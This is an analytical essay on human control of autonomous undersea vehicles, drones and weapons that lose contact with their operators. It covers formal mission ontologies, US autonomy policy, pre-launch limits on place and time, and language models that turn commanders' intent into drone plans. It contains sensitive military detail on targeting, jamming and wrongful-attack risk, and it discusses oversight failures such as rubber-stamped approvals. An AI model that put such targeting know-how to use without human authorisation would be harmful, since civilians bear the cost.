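Loops are unavoidable at the tactical level. Suppose area A contains obstacles and the vehicle has no map. It can divide the area into squares and use depth-first search. It moves into an open square it hasn't visited and looks for its target. If it can't go any further, it returns to the previous square, marks the one it just left as closed and tries another direction. It repeats these steps until it finds the target or runs out of squares.

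This always works eventually if the area is finite and the map stays the same, but nobody can test the software on every possible seabed. Even a ten-by-ten grid, with each square either open or blocked, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, or about 10³⁰. Testers can instead check that each step leads to the right next step.

The group sets a time limit on the search. If the search has not ended by then, the tactical level stops it and reports that the goal has failed. The mission orders already include a branch for failure, so the machine goes to area B after a fault in the search program, as it would after any other failed search. The time limit also lets the group accept experimental software at the tactical level, because the strategic level receives one of three answers whatever the software does.

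The group has not always classified timeouts the same way. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) includes them in the third outcome, with violations and cases in which the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded. The classification affects where the vehicle goes next, because it tries area B after a failed search of area A but skips area B and heads for the rendezvous after a violation.

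Timeouts deal with software that never finishes, but not with software that finishes on time and reports the wrong answer. If the vehicle mistakes a rock for its target, the strategic level records a success and orders a sample, and every later step still follows the approved orders.

### Checking the orders before launch

The group writes its missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, which uses terms that sailors would recognise. Its lower levels include orders to steer a course or go to a depth. Its strategic level has 12 kinds of goal, including search, patrol, rendezvous, jam and attack. A search goal might specify a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres, a range of depths and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a target, and leave the route to the vehicle.

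The language stores orders as structured text with labelled fields that both people and software can read. A program can reject an order with a missing field or an impossible value, but it can't tell that an officer who typed 75 metres meant 50. The vocabulary was also unfinished in 2020. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) lists attack, the goal that most needs an exact definition, and environmental sampling as only partly defined.

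Many robots use their own command languages, so the group also writes converters. The converters make the method usable on more vehicles, but they reintroduce the translation step the group wanted to avoid. An officer who approves the original orders also has to trust the converter.

Orders can be well formed and still make no sense, so the group adds a second check, the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology formally describes the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. This one covers missions, goals, constraints, vehicles and vehicle features. Under its rules, a mission starts with exactly one goal, each outcome of a goal leads to at most one next goal, and every constraint applies to at least one goal. Software called a reasoner can then find contradictions and infer unstated facts, such as that a constraint on the whole mission also applies to each of its goals.

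The ontology should also match missions to vehicles. The search-and-sample mission shouldn't go to a vehicle that has no sampler or can't detect ships at 5,000 metres. But Brutzman reported that description logic, on which the ontology is built, can't express two of the most important rules, which require a vehicle to be able to identify every constraint on its mission and accomplish every goal. The ban on loops also needs separate software. An ordinary program can check each constraint for a matching sensor, so this limitation can be worked around, but the group chose description logic for its rigour and it doesn't cover everything they need to prove.

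Part of the difficulty is that this kind of ontology treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If nobody has recorded whether a vehicle can detect ships, the reasoner won't infer that the vehicle can't. A safety check usually needs to treat a missing fact as false.

No version of the ontology can check whether the facts people enter are true or the limits they choose are sensible. It can confirm that the vehicle has a sonar listed against the ship-detection constraint, but not that the sonar works in the water where the vehicle is going. It would also allow the 20-metre depth limit, although some fully laden supertankers extend deeper than that.

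These checks work the same way whoever writes the orders. If a language model drafted a mission from an officer's description, software could still reject loops and missing branches, and the officer could still trace the runs. But a draft can pass every automatic check without being what the officer meant, and approving a finished draft is easier than thinking through each branch while writing it. Tracing the runs, though slow, would therefore matter more when a model writes the draft.

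Approving orders serves no purpose if somebody changes them afterwards. Brutzman and colleagues therefore propose digital signatures, so that a vehicle can confirm who sent an order and that nobody has altered it, and encryption, so that an enemy who captures the vehicle can't read its data. They also suggest a shared, sequential record of messages. If an enemy took over a vehicle and used it to attack a neutral ship, the commander could use the record to show that no approved order had led to the attack. The record would also reveal missing messages, which matters if one of them withdrew a permission. But a vehicle out of contact can't compare its copy with anyone else's, so it may detect the gap only after it has acted.

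### What the group has tested

The group took parts of this to sea in the mid-1990s on Phoenix, a vehicle about 6 feet long and weighing around 600 pounds. Its strategic level used Prolog to work out from facts, rules and goals whether there was a way to carry out the mission, rather than following a fixed set of branches. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the researchers concluded that, in general, they couldn't prove such a system correct for a given mission. A contradiction among the rules might have made its behaviour unpredictable.

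Aries, which was about 8 feet long and weighed around 1,000 pounds, replaced it in the early 2000s and carried out longer and more complex missions. This time the researchers used a finite set of states, and they could show that the missions were programmed as intended by working through every possible outcome. Aries completed its planned work before they retired it.

These trials are good evidence that a vehicle can carry out written goals alone at sea, but they didn't test ethical constraints, because neither vehicle had any. Brutzman and colleagues write that the group began to see the need for such constraints only in the early 2010s, when it was considering larger and more powerful robots.

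Their 2020 report describes four naval missions that do include them. Raytheon Missiles & Defense, a weapons manufacturer, funded the work and employed Wu, one of the three authors. Each mission is harder than the last and corresponds to a level at which the authors think a navy could qualify a machine, as it does sailors.

| Mission | What the vehicle does | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard (basic) | Finds the sailor and stays close until rescue | Little, since the ship is near enough to take over |
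| Lifeboat (intermediate) | Finds and follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon and relays messages | Distance, loops and gaps in contact |
| Pirate boats (advanced) | Catches up with pirates attacking a merchant ship, warns them and may attack | Lethal force, long duration and possible loss of contact |
| Hospital ship (operational standard) | Responds to warship signals that come from a hospital ship | Deliberate deception |

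In the most revealing case, an enemy has made a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals. In one version, a swarm of robots detects the signals and attacks at once, which the paper calls a war crime. In the other, the robots compare the signals with other evidence about the ship's identity and need a person's permission to use lethal force. They receive no permission, so they don't attack, but they report the threat and start looking for whoever is behind it.

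This comparison shows that mission orders can include the right safeguards, but not that a vehicle would detect the deception, because the outcomes of both versions were written into the diagrams. The second version also adds both better identification and human permission, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Loss of contact makes the role of permission harder to assess. The report allows a person to authorise lethal force "either in real-time or in advance". If the robots need real-time permission, an enemy can prevent an attack by jamming, as with the cautious default. If the commander gives permission before launch, the robots can attack, but the commander will not have seen the false signals. The hospital ship's safety then depends entirely on the robots' ability to identify it.

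By 2020 the researchers had run an eight-phase simulation of the sailor mission with a person interacting with it. They had also laid out all four missions in the group's simulator, but wrote that every mission still needed a full demonstration, and they left field experiments to future work. In July 2025 the Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, also cited simulation playback as its demonstration. Simulations can reveal mistakes in the orders, but they are much weaker evidence that a vehicle will detect a violation at sea, where water, weather and an enemy can all affect its sensors.

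### Constraints and the sensors behind them

The main objection to the group's position is that a constraint is only as good as the sensor that detects its violation. For example, whether the vehicle can obey the rule about keeping 1,000 metres from surface vessels can depend on its detection range. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres a second and a ship is heading straight for it at 10. Because the ship is five times as fast, even the best escape course can take the vehicle clear by at most a fifth of the distance at which it first detects the ship. If it detects the ship at 5,000 metres, it can just manage 1,000 metres. If it doesn't detect the ship until 3,000 metres, it can get no more than 600 metres clear and will break the constraint, however good the orders are.

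If the software never detects a ship, it treats the constraint as satisfied. The separate requirement that the vehicle be able to detect ships within 5,000 metres is meant to prevent this, but the vehicle has to assess that ability itself. A self-test can confirm that the sonar is on and producing data, but it may not show that a layer of warmer water is bending the sound away from a ship. Small error rates also add up. A vehicle that misses one ship in a hundred and meets 50 on a long mission has about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one, assuming the misses are independent.

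The group starts from the premise that robots do exactly what programmers and operators tell them, even when that isn't what those people meant. This is a good description of the strategic level, where a person can read every branch, but a poor one of learned perception. Engineers train a neural network on examples, and nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a trawler from a patrol boat. The network may give the same answer every time it receives the same image, but nobody can check all the possible images as a tester checks 18 runs.

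The group replies that learned software should have a subordinate role. Brutzman, writing alone and with colleagues, accepts that careful use of machine learning can help identify ships from noisy sensor data, but considers it unsuitable for following rules of engagement or the laws of war. The group would have a person confirm the identification before a machine uses lethal force, and wants navies to test each type of vehicle before qualifying it for a mission.

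This limits the damage that learned software can do, because a network can't add a goal or skip a constraint check. But the check can depend on the network's output, and a rule that forbids attacks on hospital ships gives no protection if the network has labelled the ship a destroyer. While there is a link, human confirmation would catch some of these errors. Without one, the case for written orders depends on qualification tests, which would have to measure how often the sensors are wrong in realistic conditions as well as whether the vehicle follows its orders.

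The group also argues that the sea is an easier place to start. Brutzman and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that few civilians are under water, that charts usually show seabed structures and that trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate. The Naval Postgraduate School describes telling friend from foe as much simpler on the ocean than on land. This argument is persuasive for a vehicle taking samples at depth, but less so for one that may attack surface ships. The group's own hospital-ship scenario depends on an enemy making identification difficult, and the 2020 report recalls the 2000 attack on the USS *Cole*, when al-Qaeda bombers approached in a small boat that didn't look like a threat.

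Some limits can't become constraints, however good the sensors are. Brutzman and colleagues required in 2013 that every constraint have a definite yes-or-no answer, whether from a person, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors. Distances, depths and time windows meet this test, but proportionality, the legal requirement that harm to civilians be reasonable in light of the military objective, does not. In the same paper, they call the concerns behind proportionality "vaguely-defined and imprecisely quantifiable".

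For such cases the paper proposes that the vehicle recognise when it may be approaching a legal or moral limit, then either go home or refer the decision to its commander. For example, a vehicle might be following an enemy submarine that illegally enters a protected marine reserve. If the vehicle is out of contact, it can't refer the decision, so it has to abandon the pursuit unless someone anticipated marine reserves before launch and wrote instructions for them.

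## The case for limiting place, time and targets before launch

A commander can confine a vehicle to an area marked on a chart, but nobody can write instructions for every marine reserve it might enter. People who favour firm limits before launch would let a weapon choose what to attack only if the target is of a kind the commander has named, the attack falls within an area and a period the commander has set, and testers have shown that the weapon works in such conditions. On this view, the commander exercises human judgement when authorising the attack, and losing the link afterwards doesn't undo that judgement.

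Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a future air-to-air missile used where communications don't work. After a commander has authorised the use of force, an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to find an enemy aircraft, and flies into it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, counts both the authorisation and the launch as human judgement. He sees little difference between this missile and existing radar-guided ones, except that the new seeker is smarter.

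### What US policy requires

The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in 2017 and 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and doesn't require a person "in the loop", a phrase that Horowitz says his office left out on purpose. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that only defend ships or bases, such as the Phalanx gun, are exempt from this review.

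The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons required a weapon to complete its engagements in a time frame consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it couldn't, it had to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing the engagement", according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the think tank CNAS by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and other operational constraints. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) gives a stricter summary of the current duty, in which a weapon that can't finish within its limits must get new guidance from a person, and if it can't get any, must destroy itself or return to base.

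Under either wording, an autonomous weapon that loses contact keeps its permission to attack until the authorised period ends, as long as it stays within its limits, because it is still doing what the commander authorised. It must then stop, because it cannot receive a new instruction without a link. Under the cautious default, losing contact is itself a reason to give up that permission.

The 2012 version was stricter about semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what a person has chosen. As CNAS quotes the rule, designers had to ensure that these weapons didn't attack targets or groups of targets "that have not been previously selected" by an authorised operator. This rule matters most when communications fail. A drone that loses its link after its operator has chosen a tank may finish attacking that tank, but it may not pick another if the tank has gone. Autonomous weapons have approval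 to find their own targets, so limits on place, time and type of target have to restrict what they attack, as the operator's choice does for a semi-autonomous weapon.

In January 2026, Deveraux still treated the 2023 version of the directive as current policy. He objected that it explains how to develop autonomous weapons but gives commanders little help in deciding when to use them, and that it uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without a clear meaning. In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025) similarly complains that the directive gives only broad parameters for lost communications.

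### Who decides what, and when

Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, proposes four requirements: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Under certification, the staff who plan missions and operate the weapons would have to train and qualify, much as the Army already qualifies observers who direct fire. The authority to release a weapon would depend on its type. A division or joint task force might release one that flies deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release a less controversial one.

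The Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. Commanders would set other restrictions with a checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may go without human contact. Compulsory reports and investigations would hold people accountable, perhaps with a database of mishaps like the one the military keeps for aviation. If certified staff had planned a lawful attack this way, their planning would count as appropriate human judgement, and nobody would need to approve each target.

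In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes different limits for different parts of the battlefield. A drone might fly over a village, a friendly platoon and an empty stretch of enemy ground in one flight. A single rule for the whole flight would have to be strict enough for the village, and most of the benefit of autonomy would be lost. Carey would have commanders divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each and set the highest level of autonomy allowed there for a fixed period. Testers would separately rate how well each system performs each task. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of target on its own. In a cell with a hospital, only a more highly rated system could do so, and any other would need direct human control.

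The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary or a deadline without a link. If its permission expires, it switches to its most restrictive mode. But it needs an accurate position, and navigation drifts when an enemy jams satellite signals. Suppose its estimated position could be 500 metres out and the hospital's cell begins 300 metres away. Its software can't reliably determine which cell it is in, so under the Lieber Institute proposal the drone shouldn't be certified to operate autonomously there.

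Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for machines that will act when nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments to accept or refuse if they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. In simulation, they would slow down fast events, or speed up a long undersea voyage, until a person could follow and judge each decision. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the facts can't take moral responsibility for what the machine does, just as a doctor can't rely on a patient's consent if the patient had misleading information.

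The document would describe the machine, the conditions it can operate in, its permitted missions, the law that applies, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between manufacturer and commander, and cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the machine must keep. Devitt leaves the actual limits to each country. Her less controversial examples include robots that enter a collapsed tunnel to look for miners.

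Bell, an Army colonel, is the most cautious of the four. He thinks a weapon that has completely lost communications should generally not attack. He would allow exceptions only for specific responses that commanders have vetted and engineers have programmed beforehand. For these, the weapon would also need strict limits on area and time, and a fail-safe such as returning to base or switching itself off.

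| Proposal | Who decides before launch | What they decide | What the weapon may do without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deveraux | Certified staff plan, and a commander with the right authority approves | Types of target, area, flight path and time without contact | Attack within those limits |
| Lieber Institute | Testers rate the system, and commanders classify each cell | The highest level of autonomy for each cell and period | Change modes at boundaries and deadlines |
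| Devitt | A commander, with a team of experts | Scenarios, permitted actions and acceptable risks | Compare what it senses with the scenarios and take an authorised action |
| Bell | Commanders vet each response | A few responses, with strict limits on area and time | Usually hold fire, with a few vetted exceptions |

Deveraux and Carey disagree with Bell mainly about whether a weapon that loses contact still has permission to act. Deveraux and Carey think it does if it stays within its limits, while Bell thinks it does only if somebody has approved an exception. Bell also counts the ability to intervene as part of "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners for a treaty use and that the US government rejects. Nobody can intervene once the link is lost, so his exceptions fall short of his own standard. He tries to compensate with tighter limits and more responsibility for the commander.

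### How risk grows with area and time

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US military developed LOCAAS, a small flying munition, to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. Its tests were successful, but CNAS reports that defence leaders never fielded it because they thought it too likely to attack the wrong thing, especially as the search area or mission length grew. A data link would have let operators send the weapon instructions, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something new to attack.

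A simple formula shows why area and duration matter so much:

*E* = *A* × *T* × *r* × *p*

Here *E* is the expected number of wrongful attacks, *A* is the area, *T* is the duration of the search, *r* is the number of look-alike objects that appear per square kilometre per hour, and *p* is the chance that the weapon misidentifies one as a target and attacks it.

LOCAAS's search area was about 160 square kilometres. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the search lasts half an hour, a look-alike such as a long fuel lorry turns up in each square kilometre once every 50 hours, and the weapon attacks one look-alike in a hundred.

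| | Area (km²) | Time (hours) | Look-alikes it meets | Wrongful attacks per 1,000 launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limits | 160 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Double the area | 320 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Double the time | 160 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Double both | 320 | 1 | 6.4 | 64 |

Doubling both the area and the time quadruples the expected number of mistakes, because the formula multiplies the two. A commander who agrees to this may think of it as only doubling the mission.

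The formula is approximate. It assumes that the weapon can watch the whole box and that new look-alikes keep arriving. If all the look-alikes were parked there from the start and the weapon checked each one once, extra time would add nothing and the risk would only double. A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can make only one wrongful attack, and it makes none if it finds a real launcher first, so the true figures would be somewhat lower.

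The type of target and the place affect *r* and *p*, and can make even a very long search fairly safe. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. It ignored surface ships, and when it detected a hostile submarine, it released a torpedo without human approval. CNAS rates its risk of a wrongful attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Landmines also stay active for a long time, but they lie where civilians walk and can't distinguish a soldier from a child, so both *r* and *p* are high. Bell cites the history of landmines as a reason for strict limits on time and area.

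Commanders have to make the box large enough for the weapon to find its target. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew towards a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing, it searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. At 30 knots, a ship can travel up to 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle covers about 2,800. Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the area. If the search also takes twice as long, the formula gives eight times the risk. If a commander refuses to enlarge the box, the missile is more likely to miss the ship.

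### When the facts change after launch

The formula also assumes that the rate of look-alikes stays constant. Suppose a commander classifies a valley as empty of civilians when the nearest village is 10 kilometres away. If fighting reaches the village, people fleeing by car at 40 kilometres an hour can be in the valley within 15 minutes. The commander can rely on the classification for only 15 minutes after the valley was last checked. If the weapon takes ten minutes to get there, it has five minutes left to search. If the commander allowed an hour instead, the weapon could still be attacking long after civilian cars had arrived.

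The limit on targets may not protect civilians either. In one of Deveraux's hypothetical missions, loitering munitions watch an enemy supply route and may attack any convoy of three or more vehicles. A line of families' cars would meet that condition. For a different mission, he suggests allowing attacks only on armoured or tracked vehicles. That rule would exclude the cars, but also most of the lorries the munitions were supposed to stop.

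The Lieber Institute post accepts that getting the map's cells right, and keeping them right as the battle moves, is "the real work". It notes that military staffs already gather the necessary intelligence. But jamming, which the post gives as a reason for using autonomy, can stop a drone from receiving a map updated with that intelligence. The drone then depends on its own sensors and on the expiry time. Short expiry times protect civilians better, but they rule out distant targets and long searches.

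Surrender is a harder problem, because a tank whose crew surrenders after launch still falls within the limits on target, place and time. Deveraux discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones depends on context that is extremely difficult to program. Sparrow nevertheless accepts that in several kinds of warfare a machine might recognise surrender very accurately, and that a weapon that couldn't might still be ethical where surrender is rare. Deveraux answers that these weapons don't have to target soldiers on foot. It could also help to use weapons that home in only on radar signals. A crew could then stop being a target by switching off its radar, which wouldn't work against a weapon that recognises launchers by their shape.

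Defenders of advance limits also point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell. In 2018 the US delegation to the UN compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same ground. The comparison is convincing when the whole area is a military objective, since hitting anything in it serves the attack. It is less convincing when the weapon selects which object to hit in a 62-square-mile area that may contain farms and roads. It is weaker still when the weapon loiters, because it may act on information that is hours old, while a shell usually lands soon after firing.

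Medicine gives a mixed precedent for decisions made this far ahead. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because decisions near the end of life shift quickly with the patient's condition. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that the machine will keep to the agreement. This only partly answers the problem, because if nobody foresaw the situation, a machine that always keeps to the agreement will carry out the wrong plan more reliably than a doctor would.

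Devitt adds that planners have to consider what a machine should do about emergencies outside its mission. She asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens, and whether it should reveal its location to do so. Limits on area, time and targets don't answer these questions, so someone has to think of them before the vessel leaves.

### What makes advance control more than a formality

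The Lieber Institute post says an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The same thing could happen before launch, since a commander with 300 cells to classify in an hour has 12 seconds for each. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI once AI can classify cells better than people, provided people still make the decision. But a commander could approve a finished map without thinking as easily as a finished set of mission orders.

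Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, examine this problem for AI agents in general rather than for weapons. Their main example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour, from sorting messages to declining meetings. She can't check each one without losing the benefit of the agent, so she has to exercise control beforehand, which they call anticipatory oversight. She writes an agenda that covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her.

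An agenda gives the person who sets it control over an agent only if changing the agenda would change the agent's behaviour. Testers could apply the same standard to a weapon by moving the boundary around a hospital in a simulation and checking whether the weapon's attacks move too. If they don't, the boundary has no effect on the weapon. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make an agenda effective: training the agent to respond to it, building restrictions into the agent's decision software, and adding outside barriers that work whatever the agent tries to do. For a weapon, an outside barrier might be a separate device that disarms the warhead whenever the weapon leaves its permitted area.

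The research leader also has to inspect the results and revise the agenda. Her agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting and still, over a week, turn away mostly students who need supervision, a pattern she couldn't see from any single refusal. Authorising weapons one launch at a time can hide a similar problem. Under the original limits in the LOCAAS example, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.016 per launch, which may seem acceptable. Over fifty such launches it is 0.8, so somebody has to be responsible for the total as well as for each launch.

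A weapon that is out of contact can't easily hand decisions back to people, and its attacks are hard to inspect. If it can't reach anyone in a doubtful case, it will usually have to hold fire. Deveraux accepts that the munitions on the supply route he describes could make attacks that nobody knows about, and he suggests sending reconnaissance afterwards. A munition that destroys itself also destroys any record it hasn't transmitted. Devitt proposes that a machine hand over its records when communications resume, which suits an undersea vehicle that returns much better than a weapon that doesn't. Commanders would have to learn about single-use weapons mostly from trials before launch, where they can observe every attack but can't reproduce everything an enemy might do.

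## The case for giving the machine the commander's intent

Limits on place and time can keep a drone out of the wrong valley, but they don't help when its task has stopped making sense. Suppose a rescue drone's camera picks up the missing walker's red rucksack at the edge of the search area. The drone's program has no instructions for finding a rucksack, so it turns round and flies the next leg of its pattern, away from the best clue anyone has. A human searcher out of radio contact would carry on along the path, because the job was to find the walker and the search area was only a guess about where to look.

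Armies that practise mission command, which leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve a goal, rely on the commander's intent (the purpose, key tasks and end state) when orders go out of date or headquarters stops answering. People who want to give machines the commander's intent think a drone should be able to do the same.

Matthew Corbett applied the idea to drones in *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), an article for the Modern War Institute. Corbett is a US Army intelligence officer who leads a research team at the Army Cyber Institute. His article starts with the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the link between small drones and their operators. Some drones can fly without the link, but they follow a rigid plan and can't change their tasks unless a person steps in.

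### A reconnaissance drone under jamming

Corbett's example is fictional. A ground unit has to find and destroy certain enemy equipment, which planners have listed in order of importance and expect to be in several marked areas. The unit launches small drones with cameras and possibly weapons, and jamming soon cuts them off from their operators. Each drone then goes through these steps:

1. It reverts to the key tasks that the unit loaded before launch.
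2. It flies to the marked areas in sequence. If the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation, it estimates its position from motion sensors and from a map it builds of its surroundings.
3. Its recognition software compares the video with the list of equipment.
4. When something matches, the software estimates the object's coordinates.
5. The drone flies back towards the place where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can report.
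6. The operator sends it out again with the same intent or a new one.

The drone finds targets but doesn't have to strike them. Corbett acknowledges that the drone's report will probably lead another unit to attack, so a mistake by the drone can still kill someone. But people receive the report before anyone fires.

Those people depend on the coordinates, which may be inaccurate. If a drone 100 metres up measures a lorry at 10 degrees below the horizontal, it will place the lorry 567 metres away on flat ground (100 ÷ tan 10°). If the true angle is 9 degrees, the lorry is 631 metres away, and shells aimed at the estimate will land 64 metres short. At 45 degrees, the same one-degree error shifts the estimate by less than 4 metres, so the drone should get close before it measures. Any error in the drone's own position adds to this. The report is also old by the time it arrives. If the drone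 needs ten minutes to get back into contact, a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be more than 6 kilometres away.

Corbett wrote that the necessary technology existed but no single military drone combined it. Ukraine had fielded an armed drone that could recognise objects. Researchers had software that extracted tasks from written intent, though little of that work was military, and he knew of none that combined target recognition with navigation without satellites. US Army engineers have since begun pairing recognition software with software for drone autonomy and teamwork, ahead of a live flight test in Arizona, according to Executive Gov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*.

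### Turning a purpose into data

Before a drone can act on the intent, somebody has to convert it into things its software can compare and test.

| Part of the intent | Form that software can use | In the reconnaissance example |
|---|---|---|
| Key tasks | Actions the drone can already carry out | Visit each area, scan it, report |
| End state | A condition that software can check | The unit has coordinates for the listed equipment |
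| Priorities | A ranking or a set of weights | The order of the equipment list |
| Limits | Conditions that must hold | Find the equipment but don't attack it |

The table has no row for the purpose. Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part of the commander's intent to translate for a machine, but a soldier falls back on the purpose when the key tasks no longer fit the situation.

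Christopher Miller, who designed software for supervising unmanned vehicles, worked on this problem long before today's drones. His *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways a supervisor can delegate: name a goal, prescribe a plan, rule things out, require certain steps along the way, or set a policy by stating how much better some outcomes are than others.

His Playbook program borrows from sports teams, whose players know what to do when the coach calls a play. An operator planning an air mission might choose the play "airfield denial". The software has a model of that play, with a flight in, an attack and a flight out. The operator adds a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous, and can either fill in more detail or leave the rest to the software. As few as five selections can produce a plan for several aircraft. If the target is too far for the fuel on board, the software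 reports that the mission won't work. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) argued that this kind of delegation needs a model of tasks that supervisor and subordinate share, so that the supervisor can give orders in broad terms or in detail.

Miller suggests that supervisors set policies when they have to give instructions well ahead for circumstances they mostly can't anticipate. He built software that uses such policies to allocate radio capacity. A commander might rate the importance of requests for weather information at 0.2 out of 1, but at 0.8 if a reconnaissance unit is asking on behalf of a particular division. The software applies the most specific rule that fits, and can combine it with the policies of more senior commanders.

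A policy is also the only one of his five methods that still works as designed without a link. The other four require a machine that can't do what the supervisor asked to report the problem, while a policy lets it pick the best outcome it can still reach. But that choice is only as good as the policy's weights, which have to cover trade-offs the commander hasn't yet faced.

Miller described this work as a proof of concept. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which people used a simple Playbook to direct up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could call plays, steer the robots manually or do both. The experiments tested delegation by supervisors who could watch the game and call another play, which is much easier than delegating once for a whole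 period without contact.

### The Army's request, and language models as translators

In October 2025 Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division said that AI would start to help his soldiers "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot". He described the threshold as a drone's ability to understand commander's intent, according to Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’*. At the time, a drone ambush required four soldiers, one of them just to fly the drone. Major General Clair Gill, the Army's senior aviator, told the same meeting that soldiers could already use large language models to instruct a drone, and that algorithms then carried out the instructions "in a very disciplined fashion".

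In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into action by many kinds of unmanned vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led a partner organisation, wanted commanders to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language. Executive Gov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported later that year that the contest eliminates companies in rounds and includes live tests, and that the Pentagon plans to publish results when it ends.

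The Army has also ordered a new command for autonomous systems. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army study in which 13 soldiers operated a mixed group of crewed and robotic vehicles in a two-week simulation. Their workload stayed steady as missions grew more complex. The study tested whether soldiers could manage the machines, but not whether a machine would make good decisions after losing contact with them.

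Companies claim to be further along. Primordial Labs' Anura breaks a spoken order into steps and tracks their progress, running locally and without a large language model, according to Military Times' *Voice-controlled drones a military game-changer, Primordial Labs says* (2025). Scout AI's Fury software does use such models, and New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports the company's claim that it can take an order like "find the red vehicle" and work out the remaining steps. These company demonstrations show that the software can work, but they don't measure how often it fails.

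Researchers have measured failures, mostly in simulation. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) paired a language model that wrote flight commands with a vision model that checked whether a given object was in view. The best pair completed 40 per cent of its missions. Some runs failed because the commands were invalid, and others because the vision model missed objects or reported ones that weren't there.

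Newer models do much better on some tasks. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 turned written missions into task plans and formal specifications, from which a separate program built the controls. The program succeeded in 91.4 per cent of attempts. Scripts and human inspectors then compared the results with the original missions and found that 87.9 per cent of all attempts had produced controls that did what the mission asked. So about one in 26 of the controls that the program built successfully was wrong. For a machine about to lose contact, these errors are more worrying than failures to build any controls, because people find out about those failures before launch.

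Models can also stop short of the end state. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), every drone had to reach its assigned waypoint, land and disarm. One model, GLM, achieved this in all its runs, and a GPT model in only 20 per cent. The GPT model got the drones to their waypoints in several runs but often failed to land and disarm them. A tester who checked only the waypoints would have scored it much higher.

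Jonathan Pan, whose company works with Army brigades, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that large language models are a dead end for tactical planning because they can't reason precisely about space and time. A recent experiment partly supports him. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), a model acting as commander had to use its drones to read three numbered signs, add up the numbers and send a drone to the sign showing the total. Three commander models succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts without a map and 57 per cent with one. The models could do much of the planning if they were given a map, but jamming can make that map stale or wrong.

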